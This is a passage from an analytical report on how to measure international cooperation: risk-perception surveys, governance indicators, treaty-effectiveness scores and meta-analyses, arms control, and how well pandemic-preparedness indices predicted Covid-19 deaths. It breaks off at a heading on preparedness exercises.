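Small differences between the scores mean very little. Each respondent rated preparedness for only five randomly assigned risks, so each risk got about 200 ratings at most. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, each average has a margin of error of about 0.2, and the difference between two averages has a margin of about 0.3. The survey therefore supports the claim that people think institutions are better prepared for climate inaction than for space events, but not that people think they are better prepared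 for pandemics than for AI. The UN has promised a second report by December 2026. If the score for AI rises from 4.1 to 4.3 in that report, the rise could easily be chance. It could also come from a change in the mix of respondents, 46% of whom were from Europe and Northern America in the first survey.

The high score for climate inaction is a reason to doubt that perceived preparedness is close to actual preparedness. About 70% of respondents said that this risk was already happening, yet they rated institutions as better prepared for it than for any other risk. They may have given institutions credit for activity, such as conferences and scientific reports, rather than for success. The Multilateralism Index, by contrast, found a significant decline in performance on climate action. Respondents also rated multilateral institutions as fairly well prepared (4.6) for the collapse of multilateral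 institutions.

Perceptions are still worth collecting. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, a World Bank paper on perceptions of government, argue that people act on what they expect institutions to do, whatever the law says. They add that some problems, such as corruption, leave few records, and that outsiders' opinions are harder for governments to manipulate than a list of official reforms. They acknowledge that ideology and recent events can distort opinions.

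Expectations are especially important in a stag hunt, where accurate data on the hunters' beliefs would show part of their capacity to cooperate. But the UN asked people to rate institutions in general. It would have learned more by asking officials how likely other governments were to, for example, share samples of a new virus within a week. Researchers could later have compared the answers with what those governments did.

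Views on whether cooperation is declining can also depend on who is asked. The World Economic Forum surveyed 171 members of its expert councils, and 85% said the world was less cooperative in 2025 than in 2024. It also surveyed 799 executives, and 57% did not think changes in cooperation had made it harder to do business. The experts' views don't match the Barometer's metrics well. They were most pessimistic about technology, where 87% saw less cooperation, although the index for that pillar had risen by about 3% in 2024. Only about half saw a decline in peace and security, the pillar where the metrics had fallen most. The experts were judging 2025, a year later than the metrics, so they may have noticed a change before it reached the data, or they may have been reacting to news about tariffs and export controls. The next Barometer will presumably cover 2025, so it should help show which.

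### Telling change from noise

An index needs a fixed standard to show whether the world is improving. Until recently, the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which cover over 200 economies, had none. They combine 35 surveys and expert assessments into scores for six aspects of national government: accountability to citizens, stability, effectiveness in making policy and running public services, quality of business regulation, respect for the law, and control of corruption. The earlier method (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*) set the world average at zero every year, so if every government had become equally worse, no country's score would have changed.

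The World Bank replaced this method in December 2025 and recalculated the scores back to 1996. In the new model, Jiang and colleagues treat each source as a noisy reading of the true quality of government:

y = α + β(g + ε)

Here y is the score that a source gives a country, g is the true quality, and ε is a random error. The constants α and β convert each source to a common scale. They now stay fixed from year to year, while the world average of g can change. More reliable sources get more weight, in proportion to 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the source's error.

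Suppose that two sources place a country 1.0 and 0.6 above the world average, with error variances of 0.5 and 1. The sources get weights of 0.5 and 0.25, and the remaining 0.25 goes to the world average. The estimate is 0.65 above average, with a 90% margin of error of plus or minus 0.82. That margin is right only if the sources' errors are independent. If their experts read the same newspapers, the true uncertainty is larger. Also, if experts gradually become harsher judges, the model's fixed constants will make this look like a worldwide decline in the quality of government.

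The revised figures show little change. Regulatory quality and government effectiveness have improved significantly since 1996, although effectiveness seems to have slipped a little after 2020. Rule of law and control of corruption have no clear trend. Between 2004 and 2024, about 7% of economies improved significantly and about 6% declined. These shares are small partly because the test is strict, and it probably misses some real changes. It counts a change only if the margins of error for the two years don't overlap. In the example above, a country would have to move by more than 1.64 to pass, while the usual test for a difference between two independent estimates would require about 1.16.

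Even so, a funder couldn't use these scores to tell whether a particular reform worked. Jiang and colleagues say that changes in the indicators can't be attributed to specific policies, and the World Bank's *Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) page encourages users to look at the individual indicators behind the scores. The Bank also declines to merge the six aspects into one number, which it considers too broad to interpret. A larger problem for long-run risks is that the scores describe each country separately, and every government could be competent and honest yet refuse to cooperate with the others.

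Some of the Barometer's latest data are estimates. The World Economic Forum had no complete climate finance figures for 2024, so it assumed that this finance grew at its average rate for 2013 to 2023. It then reports that finance for cutting emissions grew by 10% in 2024, the slowest rate since 2020. That slowdown may only mean that the ten-year average was lower than the growth of recent years. The Forum also assumed no change in cross-border research spending and used forecasts for the burden of disease from 2020 to 2024. Such estimates make sense when data are late, but they can't reveal a sudden break with the past.

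Even complete data would be out of date when published. Outlook Business' *Global Cooperation Remains Resilient Amid ‘Most Uncertain Periods in Decades’* (2026) notes that the Barometer's findings came out on the day the United States announced its exit from 66 international organisations. The Barometer's data stopped a year earlier. It also excludes commitments that exist only on paper, so these departures will lower the score only if they reduce something it tracks, such as aid. The Multilateralism Index would reflect an exit from any treaty on its list sooner, but it may not have a new edition.

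### Which stages the indices cover

The general indices cover implementation most fully of the four stages of coordination, because money and activity are easy to count. They contain almost nothing on verification. Their closest measure is the number of trade disputes, which would help little in judging whether anyone could catch a country secretly making a biological weapon.

| | Detection | Agreement | Implementation | Verification |
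| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Cooperation Barometer | Partly, through health regulation scores | Security Council resolutions per conflict | Aid, climate finance and peace operations | Nothing |
| UN Global Risk Report | Perceived ability to identify each risk | No score, but lack of consensus is a common complaint | Perceived ability to reduce and mitigate each risk | No score, but lack of trust and accountability is a common complaint |
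| Multilateralism Index | Partly, through health regulation scores | Treaty membership, resolutions and vetoes | Funding, peacekeeping and social outcomes | Partly, through requests for trade consultations |
| Worldwide Governance Indicators | Nothing | Nothing between countries | Perceived quality of national government | Rule of law within countries only |

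## How can one tell whether a treaty or international organisation works?

A government that joins a treaty and obeys it may only be doing what it would have done anyway. Counts of members and meetings, which make up much of the general indices, don't measure whether the treaty changed its behaviour. To judge a particular treaty, researchers must compare what its members did with what they would have done without it, and with what they could have achieved by cooperating fully.

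### Easy promises

States keep most of their agreements, and by the mid-1990s many scholars of international law had concluded that treaties rarely need enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that high compliance does not show this, because states choose which treaties to write and seldom negotiate ones that they expect members to break. In their example, a school orchestra has lost most of its rehearsals. If it switches to easier music, it will make as few mistakes as before, and someone who counts only mistakes will decide that rehearsals are useless.

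Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cut gets deeper. Two rounds of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions. The general result is that shallow treaties can have excellent compliance with hardly any enforcement, so good compliance with them doesn't show that deeper treaties can do without enforcement.

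Arms control treaties show that compliance rates can be misleading. The American-Soviet agreement of 1972 and its successor, SALT II, required little of either country. The first froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing number, and the second would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its members cheated. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. A ranking by compliance would put the naval treaty last, although it may have restrained its members the most.

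States choose which treaties to join, which creates a similar problem. Suppose that 80% of a treaty's members follow some rule, compared with 50% of non-members. If 70% of the members would have followed it anyway, the treaty explains only 10 points of the 30-point gap. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that selection is a problem, but argues that a treaty can both attract well-behaved states and change how they behave. Evidence that members were already different therefore doesn't show that the treaty had no effect.

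### A score for effectiveness

Helm and Sprinz (1999) proposed a score that takes account of depth:

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

AP is actual performance, such as the amount by which countries cut a pollutant. NR is the no-regime counterfactual, the cut they would have made without the treaty. (Political scientists use "regime" to mean a treaty together with the rules and bodies around it.) CO is the collective optimum, the cut they would have made under a perfect treaty. A score of 0 means the treaty changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it achieved everything it could have.

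If countries cut pollution by 40 units under a treaty, would have cut it by 10 without the treaty, and would have cut it by 70 under a perfect one, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. If they would really have cut it by 25 without the treaty, the score falls to 15/45, or about 0.33, even though their actual cuts are the same. The range of possible scores is wider if the optimum is also uncertain. If the cut without the treaty could be anywhere from 10 to 25 units, and the cut under a perfect treaty anywhere from 50 to 100, the score could be as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.75.

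Helm and Sprinz tested the method on the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required its members to cut emissions of sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, by 30% between 1980 and 1993. Here are their results for Europe as a whole and for four countries. The first three columns of figures show percentage cuts, with rises shown as negative numbers.

| | Without the treaty | Actual | Optimum | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
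| All countries | 41 | 49 | 62 | 0.39 |
| France | 65 | 66 | 80 | 0.08 |
| United Kingdom | 29 | 35 | 71 | 0.14 |
| Portugal | −20 | −13 | −8 | 0.59 |
| Switzerland | 55 | 71 | 56 | 1 |

By these estimates, Europe would have cut emissions by well over 30% without any treaty, so meeting the target was weak evidence that the treaty worked. Judging individual countries by results alone would also be misleading. France gets almost no credit for its huge cut because it would have cut nearly as much anyway. Portugal scores well even though its emissions rose, because they would have risen more without the treaty.

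The Swiss score is the least reliable of the five. Switzerland's counterfactual was only about one percentage point short of the optimum, so a one-point error in its actual cut could change its score by 0.92. The same error would change the score for Europe as a whole by only 0.05. Helm and Sprinz publish this sensitivity beside each score, so readers can easily see which scores to ignore.

### Estimating what didn't happen

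Nobody can observe the counterfactual or the optimum, so both have to be estimated. For the sulphur protocol, teams in ten countries interviewed senior policy experts from government, environmental groups and universities about what their country would have done without it. Helm and Sprinz also put the questions to an expert with long experience of the treaty, and averaged the two estimates where they differed. For the nitrogen oxides protocol, they had only that expert's estimates, and they advise caution about the resulting score of 0.31.

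The experts had difficulty isolating the treaty's effect. Sulphur emissions in Eastern Europe fell sharply after 1985, but so did industrial production when the communist economies collapsed. An expert who credits the treaty with reductions caused by factory closures will underestimate how much emissions would have fallen without it, and so score the treaty too high.

Helm and Sprinz estimate the optimum from the counterfactual, which is what governments would do without a treaty. Suppose several identical countries each emit 200 units of a pollutant. The first unit of cuts costs a country 1, the second costs 2, and so on. Each unit of pollution does 10 worth of damage at home and 60 abroad. A government that cares only about its own country will cut 10 units, because the eleventh costs more than it saves at home. Under a perfect treaty, each government would also count the damage abroad,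 so it would cut 70 units. Helm and Sprinz start with the experts' estimate of the selfish cut, infer how much damage governments must think pollution does, and then work out the best joint cut.

This means that a mistake about the counterfactual also distorts the optimum. If the experts had said 25 instead of 10 for every country, the inferred damage at home would be 25 per unit. Six times as much would still fall abroad, so the optimum would be 175 units. A cut of 40 would then score 15/150, or 0.1, rather than the 0.33 it gets when the optimum stays at 70. (Helm and Sprinz assume that each unit of pollution does less harm as the total falls, which would reduce this swing.)

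The optimum also depends on whose losses count. If each unit of pollution in the example also did 30 worth of damage to future generations, the optimum would rise from 70 to 100 and the score would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. Two people could agree about everything a treaty had done and still score it differently because one cares more about the distant future. Helm and Sprinz say a worldwide defence against asteroids would be good in principle but is too expensive. Someone who gives great weight to existential risk might set the optimum differently.

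In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal respond to several objections to the score from Oran Young, a leading scholar of environmental agreements. Young thinks the method exaggerates what treaties achieve, because it assumes governments wouldn't coordinate at all without one. Hovi and colleagues reply that the experts knew how much governments already cooperated and could allow for it. This is a fair answer, though experts who have spent years on a treaty may be inclined to think it mattered. Young also points out that a treaty could score well even if its side effects did more harm than good. Hovi and colleagues agree that researchers should seriously consider adding other effects later, but prefer to keep the measure simple for now.

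They also argue that a biased score can still show whether a treaty is getting better or worse, provided the bias stays about the same. Suppose the true counterfactual is 10, experts estimate it at 25, and the optimum is 70. If countries increase their cuts from 40 to 50, the true score rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and the biased one from 0.33 to 0.56. But new technology can change the counterfactual. If cheaper equipment raises it from 10 to 25 while actual cuts grow from 40 to 45, the true score falls from 0.5 to 0.44, but an expert who still assumes 10 will report a rise to 0.58. This kind of error is likely over the decades that matter for long-run risks.

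### What the average treaty achieves

Another approach is to gather statistical studies of many treaties and look for a pattern. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) found 224 quantitative studies but could combine the results of only 82, which covered 53 treaties. That is about one in 4,700 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist, and researchers presumably often chose to study these because data existed.

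Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect on average. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty, including an increase in child labour. The summary suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them.

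Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. If that is right, verification does little good unless violators who are caught are penalised. The naval treaty is consistent with this. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to the ones it knew about.

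The finding about enforcement is still only a correlation. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make penalties look more effective than they are. On the other hand, Downs and colleagues would expect governments to add penalties to the deepest treaties, where cheating is most tempting, and this would make enforcement look less useful than it is. Trade rules have become stricter over time, and they point out that the World Trade Organization made retaliation much more automatic. Yet in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier, one of Hoffman's co-authors, says that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms. Traders who lose a market may be able to punish cheats without help from a treaty.

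An average over such different treaties may also not mean much. Poirier and Hoffman explain that the researchers converted every result to a Z-statistic, which is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Suppose two treaties each improve something by 2%, but one study covers 50 countries and the other covers 5,000 pairs of trading partners. If the standard error is 2 percentage points in the first study, it will be about 0.2 in the second, because there are a hundred times as many observations. The Z-statistics are then 1 and 10, although the treaties are equally effective. Trade studies often have a lot of data, so this could explain some of the gap between trade and everything else, but not all of it, because more data won't make a treaty with no effect look consistently helpful.

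The studies may also miss effects that spread beyond a treaty's members. If a treaty cuts members' emissions by 30% and leads manufacturers to sell cleaner equipment everywhere, so that non-members cut theirs by 20%, a comparison of the two groups will show an effect of only 10 percentage points. The lack of a measurable effect may also just mean that there were too few good studies. Poirier and Hoffman say that many of these treaties either haven't worked or haven't been studied rigorously enough.

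In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young compared the findings of two large quantitative projects and concluded that environmental regimes do make a difference. One of the projects relied on specialists' judgements about what would have happened without each regime. This method can detect effects on non-members, but its results partly reflect the specialists' opinions. Even for trade, *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* found that estimates varied widely in size and sometimes had opposite signs, although the average effect across 2,547 estimates from 71 papers was positive.

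In the meta-analysis, treaties that few countries negotiated seemed to work better than those from large forums. This may be because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it, but they also tend to take on harder problems. Some global dangers need nearly every country in the agreement, so negotiators of something like the WHO Pandemic Agreement can't simply limit the talks to a few countries.

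Studies also found larger effects when they measured them at signing rather than at ratification or later. Poirier thinks the negotiations themselves may change behaviour, through publicity and contact between governments. Or governments may sign when they are already about to change, which would make the effect partly an illusion. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what governments were planning before the talks began.

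### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The ozone and climate agreements show why a treaty's penalties have to be judged together with its requirements. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 both deal with greenhouse gases.

| | Depth | Enforcement | Cost of compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal | At first, half of CFC production; later, a near-total phase-out | Restrictions on trade with non-members | Fell as substitutes appeared; a fund helped poorer countries |
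| Kyoto | About 5% below 1990 emissions on average, for industrialised countries only | A shortfall, plus 30%, came off the next period's allowance | High where emissions were growing; almost nothing for Russia and Ukraine |
| Paris | Each country chooses its own target | No penalty for missing a target | Depends on the target and on the price of clean energy |

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a treaty that worked, and countries have now phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Downs and colleagues were more sceptical in 1996, citing economists who thought the protocol largely codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and noting that most of the cuts came before ratification. But if negotiations can change behaviour before a treaty becomes law, the early cuts could be an effect of the protocol. Governments also tightened its limits several times,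 so a judgement about the first version may not apply to later ones.

The effectiveness score can't settle this argument, because a treaty that gets close to the optimum may score well even if it contributed little. Suppose use of these chemicals would have fallen by 60% without the protocol and by 100% under a perfect treaty, and it actually fell by 98%. The score is 38/40, or 0.95. If use would have fallen by 95% without the protocol, the score is still 3/5, or 0.6, even though the protocol contributed only 3 percentage points instead of 38. Hovi and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps the improvement over the counterfactual, which is the figure in dispute for Montreal, separate from the distance to the optimum.

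Trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol in a way that an ordinary fine might not have, because the loss from staying out grew as more countries joined. Suppose that staying out saves a country 1 unit, and that losing trade with members costs it 2 units if every other country has joined and proportionately less if fewer have. A country then gains by joining once more than half of the others have, and after that no member gains by leaving. The protocol partly turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which governments mainly needed confidence that others would take part.

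Kyoto also had a formal penalty. A country that exceeded its limit by 10 million tonnes had to make up 13 million in the next period. But it could avoid this by refusing a target for that period or by leaving, and Canada left. The United States never ratified the protocol. Russia and Ukraine only had to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and their emissions had already fallen far below it with the collapse of Soviet industry. Countries that stayed in for the first period met their targets, some by buying credits from abroad, but their compliance is very weak evidence of how much Kyoto cut emissions. Recording only whether a treaty has an enforcement mechanism would put Kyoto in the same group as Montreal.

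Compliance is even less informative for the Paris Agreement. Countries must submit targets and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to reach them. A government can comply fully by promising what it already planned to do. This flexibility attracted almost every country, which matters for a global problem, and countries can raise their targets as clean energy gets cheaper. To find out whether Paris works, researchers have to estimate how much of the change in emissions came from the agreement rather than from cheaper solar panels. Sprinz and Helm, in *The Effect of Global Environmental Regimes*, adapted their score to problems like climate change by using political and economic costs and benefits to set both bounds. For climate change, the optimum would be especially hard to agree on because much of the damage lies far in the future.

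### Losing an agreement that worked

Coordination capacity can also disappear. The United States and Russia signed New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and let each carry out up to 18 on-site inspections of the other per year. The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

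The number of warheads would have been a poor guide to this decline, since it could have stayed the same throughout. Each side had practically the same weapons the day after the treaty expired as the day before, but by then neither had been able to send inspectors for almost six years. A yearly count of inspections would have shown the loss of verification in 2020. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Such a promise could restrain both sides for a while, but without inspections each would have to rely much more on satellites and other intelligence to check it.

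The expiry also gives researchers a rare chance to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. If both arsenals stay near the old limits for years, the treaty probably constrained them less than its supporters thought. If they grow quickly, it was probably holding them back. Neither result would be conclusive, since each country may also be reacting to China's growing arsenal or to new missile defences. The treaty was also valuable partly because it helped each side know what the other had. Even if neither country builds more weapons, both could be in more danger if each now assumes the worst about what it can't inspect.

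### Organisations that exist without working

Treaties have an end date or a record of withdrawals, but an organisation can stop working without anyone closing it. Julia Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified international economic organisations as active, dead or "zombies", which still existed but made little progress towards their goals. Only about half were active, and most of the rest were zombies. Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract talented staff and had some freedom to make policy.

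This makes a count of organisations misleading. If governments create ten new bodies in a decade while fifteen old ones turn into zombies, the count rises by ten but the number of working organisations falls by five. Gray studied economic organisations, so the proportions may differ for bodies that deal with weapons or disease. Researchers can easily apply the same method to other bodies by checking whether they still meet, fill their posts and make decisions.

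Activity alone doesn't show that a treaty or international organisation works. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes an argument by Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater that many environmental treaties suffer from "institutional paralysis", with plenty of meetings and decisions but hardly any effect on the world. In a recent case of activity without agreement, the UN talks on a plastics treaty failed for a second time in August 2025, after 12 days in Geneva that produced no progress on the text.

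Ranjit Lall (2017), in *Beyond Institutional Design*, assessed the performance of international organisations, partly using donor governments' official evaluations. He argues that governments using these organisations to promote narrow national interests are a larger problem than officials pursuing their own agendas, which is a common worry. He found that organisations with more independence in making policy performed better. Formal rules don't guarantee this independence. In his account, it comes from alliances with actors such as non-governmental organisations, and from work that is too technical for governments to control easily.

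If Lall's result holds, drafting a better charter may do little to build capacity. But the evidence is limited, because donors may think well of organisations that write good reports, and they may leave an organisation alone because it already performs well. A stronger test would compare organisations' performance before and after events that changed their independence for reasons unrelated to performance, such as the sudden loss of a major donor.

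## Do preparedness scores and exercises predict performance in a real emergency?

Covid-19 gave researchers a rare chance to test measures of capacity against a real emergency. Months before the virus appeared, an international team had scored almost every country on how well it could handle an epidemic. If the scores measured capacity, high-scoring countries should have lost fewer people than similar low-scoring ones.

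### How the scores work

The Global Health Security Index is a joint project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction and biological threats, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The first edition, published in October 2019, covered 195 countries. According to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), researchers asked 140 questions about each country, sorted into 34 indicators and six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and the quality of government. The overall score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted average of the six category scores.

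The researchers used only public information, so the scores are easy to check. But a country gets no credit for a good plan that it keeps secret, and it may get too much credit for a well-written plan that nobody has tested. NTI found that fewer than 5% of countries required yearly tests of their emergency operations centres.

The World Economic Forum's *These are the countries best prepared for health emergencies* (2020) lists the top five as the United States (83.5), the United Kingdom (77.9), the Netherlands (75.6), Australia (75.5) and Canada (75.3). The average score was 40.2, and China ranked 51st with 48.2. The United States scored highest in four of the six categories. Its weakest category was the risk environment, where it ranked 19th, according to *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, a report from the infectious disease research centre CIDRAP.

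The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a different assessment, the Joint External Evaluation, which it launched after the Ebola epidemic of 2013–16. Countries volunteer for it, and outside experts check the results. *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* describes 48 indicators in 19 areas, each scored from 1 to 5, where 4 means the country has demonstrated the capacity. The median score among 55 countries was below 4 on 43 of the indicators. WHO meant the evaluation to help each country track its own progress, not to rank countries, but researchers often average the 19 areas into a score out of 100 to compare countries.

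The two scores largely agree. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.82 between them, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. This agreement doesn't show that either score measures preparedness, because both could be measuring wealth.

### Better scores, more deaths

Haider and colleagues expected countries with higher scores to find their first case sooner and have fewer deaths. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had found imported cases. The researchers used air passenger data to estimate how likely the virus was to reach each country from China. This risk alone explained about 33% of the variation in how soon countries found a case, or about 63% if Nepal, an outlier, was left out. Adding the preparedness scores explained very little more.

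This was a weak test of detection because nobody knows when the virus reached each country. Suppose two countries both found their first case on day 28, but the first infected traveller had landed on day 10 in one and day 25 in the other. The first country took 18 days to detect the virus and the second took 3, but they look the same in the data.

Countries with higher scores had more reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020, with correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO evaluation. Age explained much of this. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths, and neither score was significantly associated with deaths once the researchers adjusted for age and other factors.

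The correlation between scores and deaths also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the main European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between a country's score and its deaths per person was 0.52. By the end of 2020 it had vanished, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, argued that the early results were largely an artefact of misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

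### Which deaths to count

Official death counts make countries that test widely and keep good records look worse. Researchers can get around this with excess deaths, the number of deaths above what they would expect in normal times. Adjusting for age takes a second step. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, did both for 183 countries, using this ratio:

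ratio = excess deaths / Σ(uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the rate at which Covid-19 killed Americans in age group i, and pᵢ is the number of people in that age group in the country. A ratio of 1 means the country lost as many people as it would have at American death rates.

Suppose the virus killed 1 in 1,000 Americans under 65 and 20 in 1,000 of those older. Countries A and B each have a million people, but 20% of people in A are over 65, compared with 5% in B. At the American death rates, expected deaths are 4,800 in A (800 + 4,000) and 1,950 in B (950 + 1,000). If A has 3,000 excess deaths and B has 2,500, their ratios of excess to expected deaths are 0.63 and 1.28, so by this measure B did about twice as badly as A. Excess deaths alone would make A look slightly deadlier. If B's doctors recorded only 500 of these deaths, while A's doctors recorded all of theirs, official figures would make A look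 six times as deadly as B.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* also compared results before and after such adjustments. In both studies, the link between the index and deaths depended on the measure used.

| Study | Deaths counted | Countries with higher scores had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* | Reported deaths | 3% more deaths for each 10% on the index (could be chance) |
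| | Adjusted for missing data | 7% fewer (could be chance) |
| | Adjusted for missing data and age | 10% fewer (borderline) |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess deaths | Slightly more deaths (correlation 0.11, could be chance) |
| | Excess deaths, adjusted for age | Fewer deaths (correlation −0.39) |
| | The same, using two other sets of estimates | No clear difference |

A correlation of −0.39 means that the index accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. After Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for income, countries with 5 more points on the index had ratios 0.21 lower on average. The world average ratio was 1.79. They mainly used the 2021 edition of the index, whose compilers had already seen part of the pandemic. The 2019 edition gave nearly identical results, so hindsight is unlikely to explain the correlation.

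The last row of the table is a bigger problem. Ledesma and colleagues took their main figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they switched to estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. They note that these estimates rely more on reported deaths, which could make countries with poor records look safer than they were and so hide the benefits of preparedness. But many countries have no complete record of deaths, so the institute fills the gaps with a model. If the model uses characteristics that resemble the index, such as the quality of health care, it could create part of the correlation. Better death records from poor countries would help to settle this. Independent researchers should also repeat the analysis because, according to the GHS Index website, some of its authors worked for NTI.

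### Wealth, government and trust

Preparedness scores don't always predict outcomes, even with better death counts. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They used the same institute's estimates and adjusted for under-reporting and age, but found no meaningful link between outcomes and either the index or the WHO evaluation.

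Unlike Ledesma and colleagues, Bollyky and colleagues analysed infection rates and death rates among infected people separately. They also adjusted for more factors, including altitude, season and body weight. Splitting the outcome might explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. If better preparation cuts infections by 10% and the death rate among infected people by 10%, it cuts deaths by 19%, and researchers might detect the total effect but miss the two smaller ones. Errors in the data would also make any real relationship look weaker. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that Afghanistan had 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a plausible range of 507 to 1,111.

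The study did find that countries had fewer infections where people trusted the government and one another, and where there was less corruption. If these links are causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by about 40%. That assumption is very uncertain, because places with little trust between people also tend to have more inequality and corruption, and the study can't show which of these led to more infections. About 61% of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

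Ledesma and colleagues' results also suggest that the general condition of a country matters more than its plans for epidemics. Of the six categories, risk environment had the strongest correlation with mortality, at −0.59, and was the only one that still predicted lower mortality with the other two sets of death estimates. One of its components, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60, stronger than that of the whole index. The United States ranked first on the index but had only the 41st lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand were among the four lowest, probably partly because islands can control their borders more easily.

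Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided the problem of missing deaths by using only 59 countries with complete monthly records. They divided each country's excess deaths by its expected deaths, which partly adjusts for age because older populations expect more deaths. Countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths relative to expected deaths in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies averaged 58 on the index and emerging economies 47, and within each group the relationship was weaker and mostly not significant.

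If deaths rose by about 5% in every advanced economy and about 15% in every emerging one, whatever their scores, higher scores would still go with fewer deaths across all the countries, because advanced economies tend to score higher. But raising a country's score without changing anything else about the country would not reduce deaths. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index may work better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. Their evidence isn't decisive, because dividing 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect, and their sample includes few poor countries.

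The WHO evaluation may be more useful for familiar diseases. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* covered 96 countries and found that the scores had limited value for predicting Covid-19 outcomes, but that countries with higher scores had lower mortality from other infectious diseases. Wealth could also explain that lower mortality. Or laboratories and vaccination programmes may work well against diseases that doctors already know, while the outcome of a new pandemic depends more on political decisions.

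### What national scores leave out

Both assessments score individual countries, so they provide little information about how well countries coordinate. Suppose ten countries each hold 10 million masks, and an outbreak strikes two that each need 40 million. If all ten share, the two countries get everything they need. If the others ban exports, the two have only a quarter of what they need. Each country's initial stockpile, and any score based on it, is the same in both cases.

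Comparing countries after a pandemic can't fill this gap. If much better sharing of vaccines and information between governments had halved deaths in every country, the correlation between national scores and deaths would have been the same. These studies can at best explain why some countries did better than others, not why the world as a whole did so badly.

The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* criticises the United States, the top-ranked country, for giving the global response little support when it should have been well placed to help others. The index also left out testing and reporting by individual states, which matter a great deal in a federal country.

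One of the index's relevant indicators records whether a country has agreements with others on responding to health emergencies. It was the only indicator on international norms still linked to lower mortality after Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for income. They mention that some European Union countries took in patients from overwhelmed neighbours and kept their borders open to health workers. But the link is small, and countries with good neighbours may find such agreements easier to make.

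Leaders could also build capacity that no national score would measure. The Independent Panel's *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities* calls for a threats council or a similar mechanism to help heads of government prepare for crises and respond to them quickly. Such a council might improve every country's response without changing its laboratories or hospitals.

### Do exercises do better?

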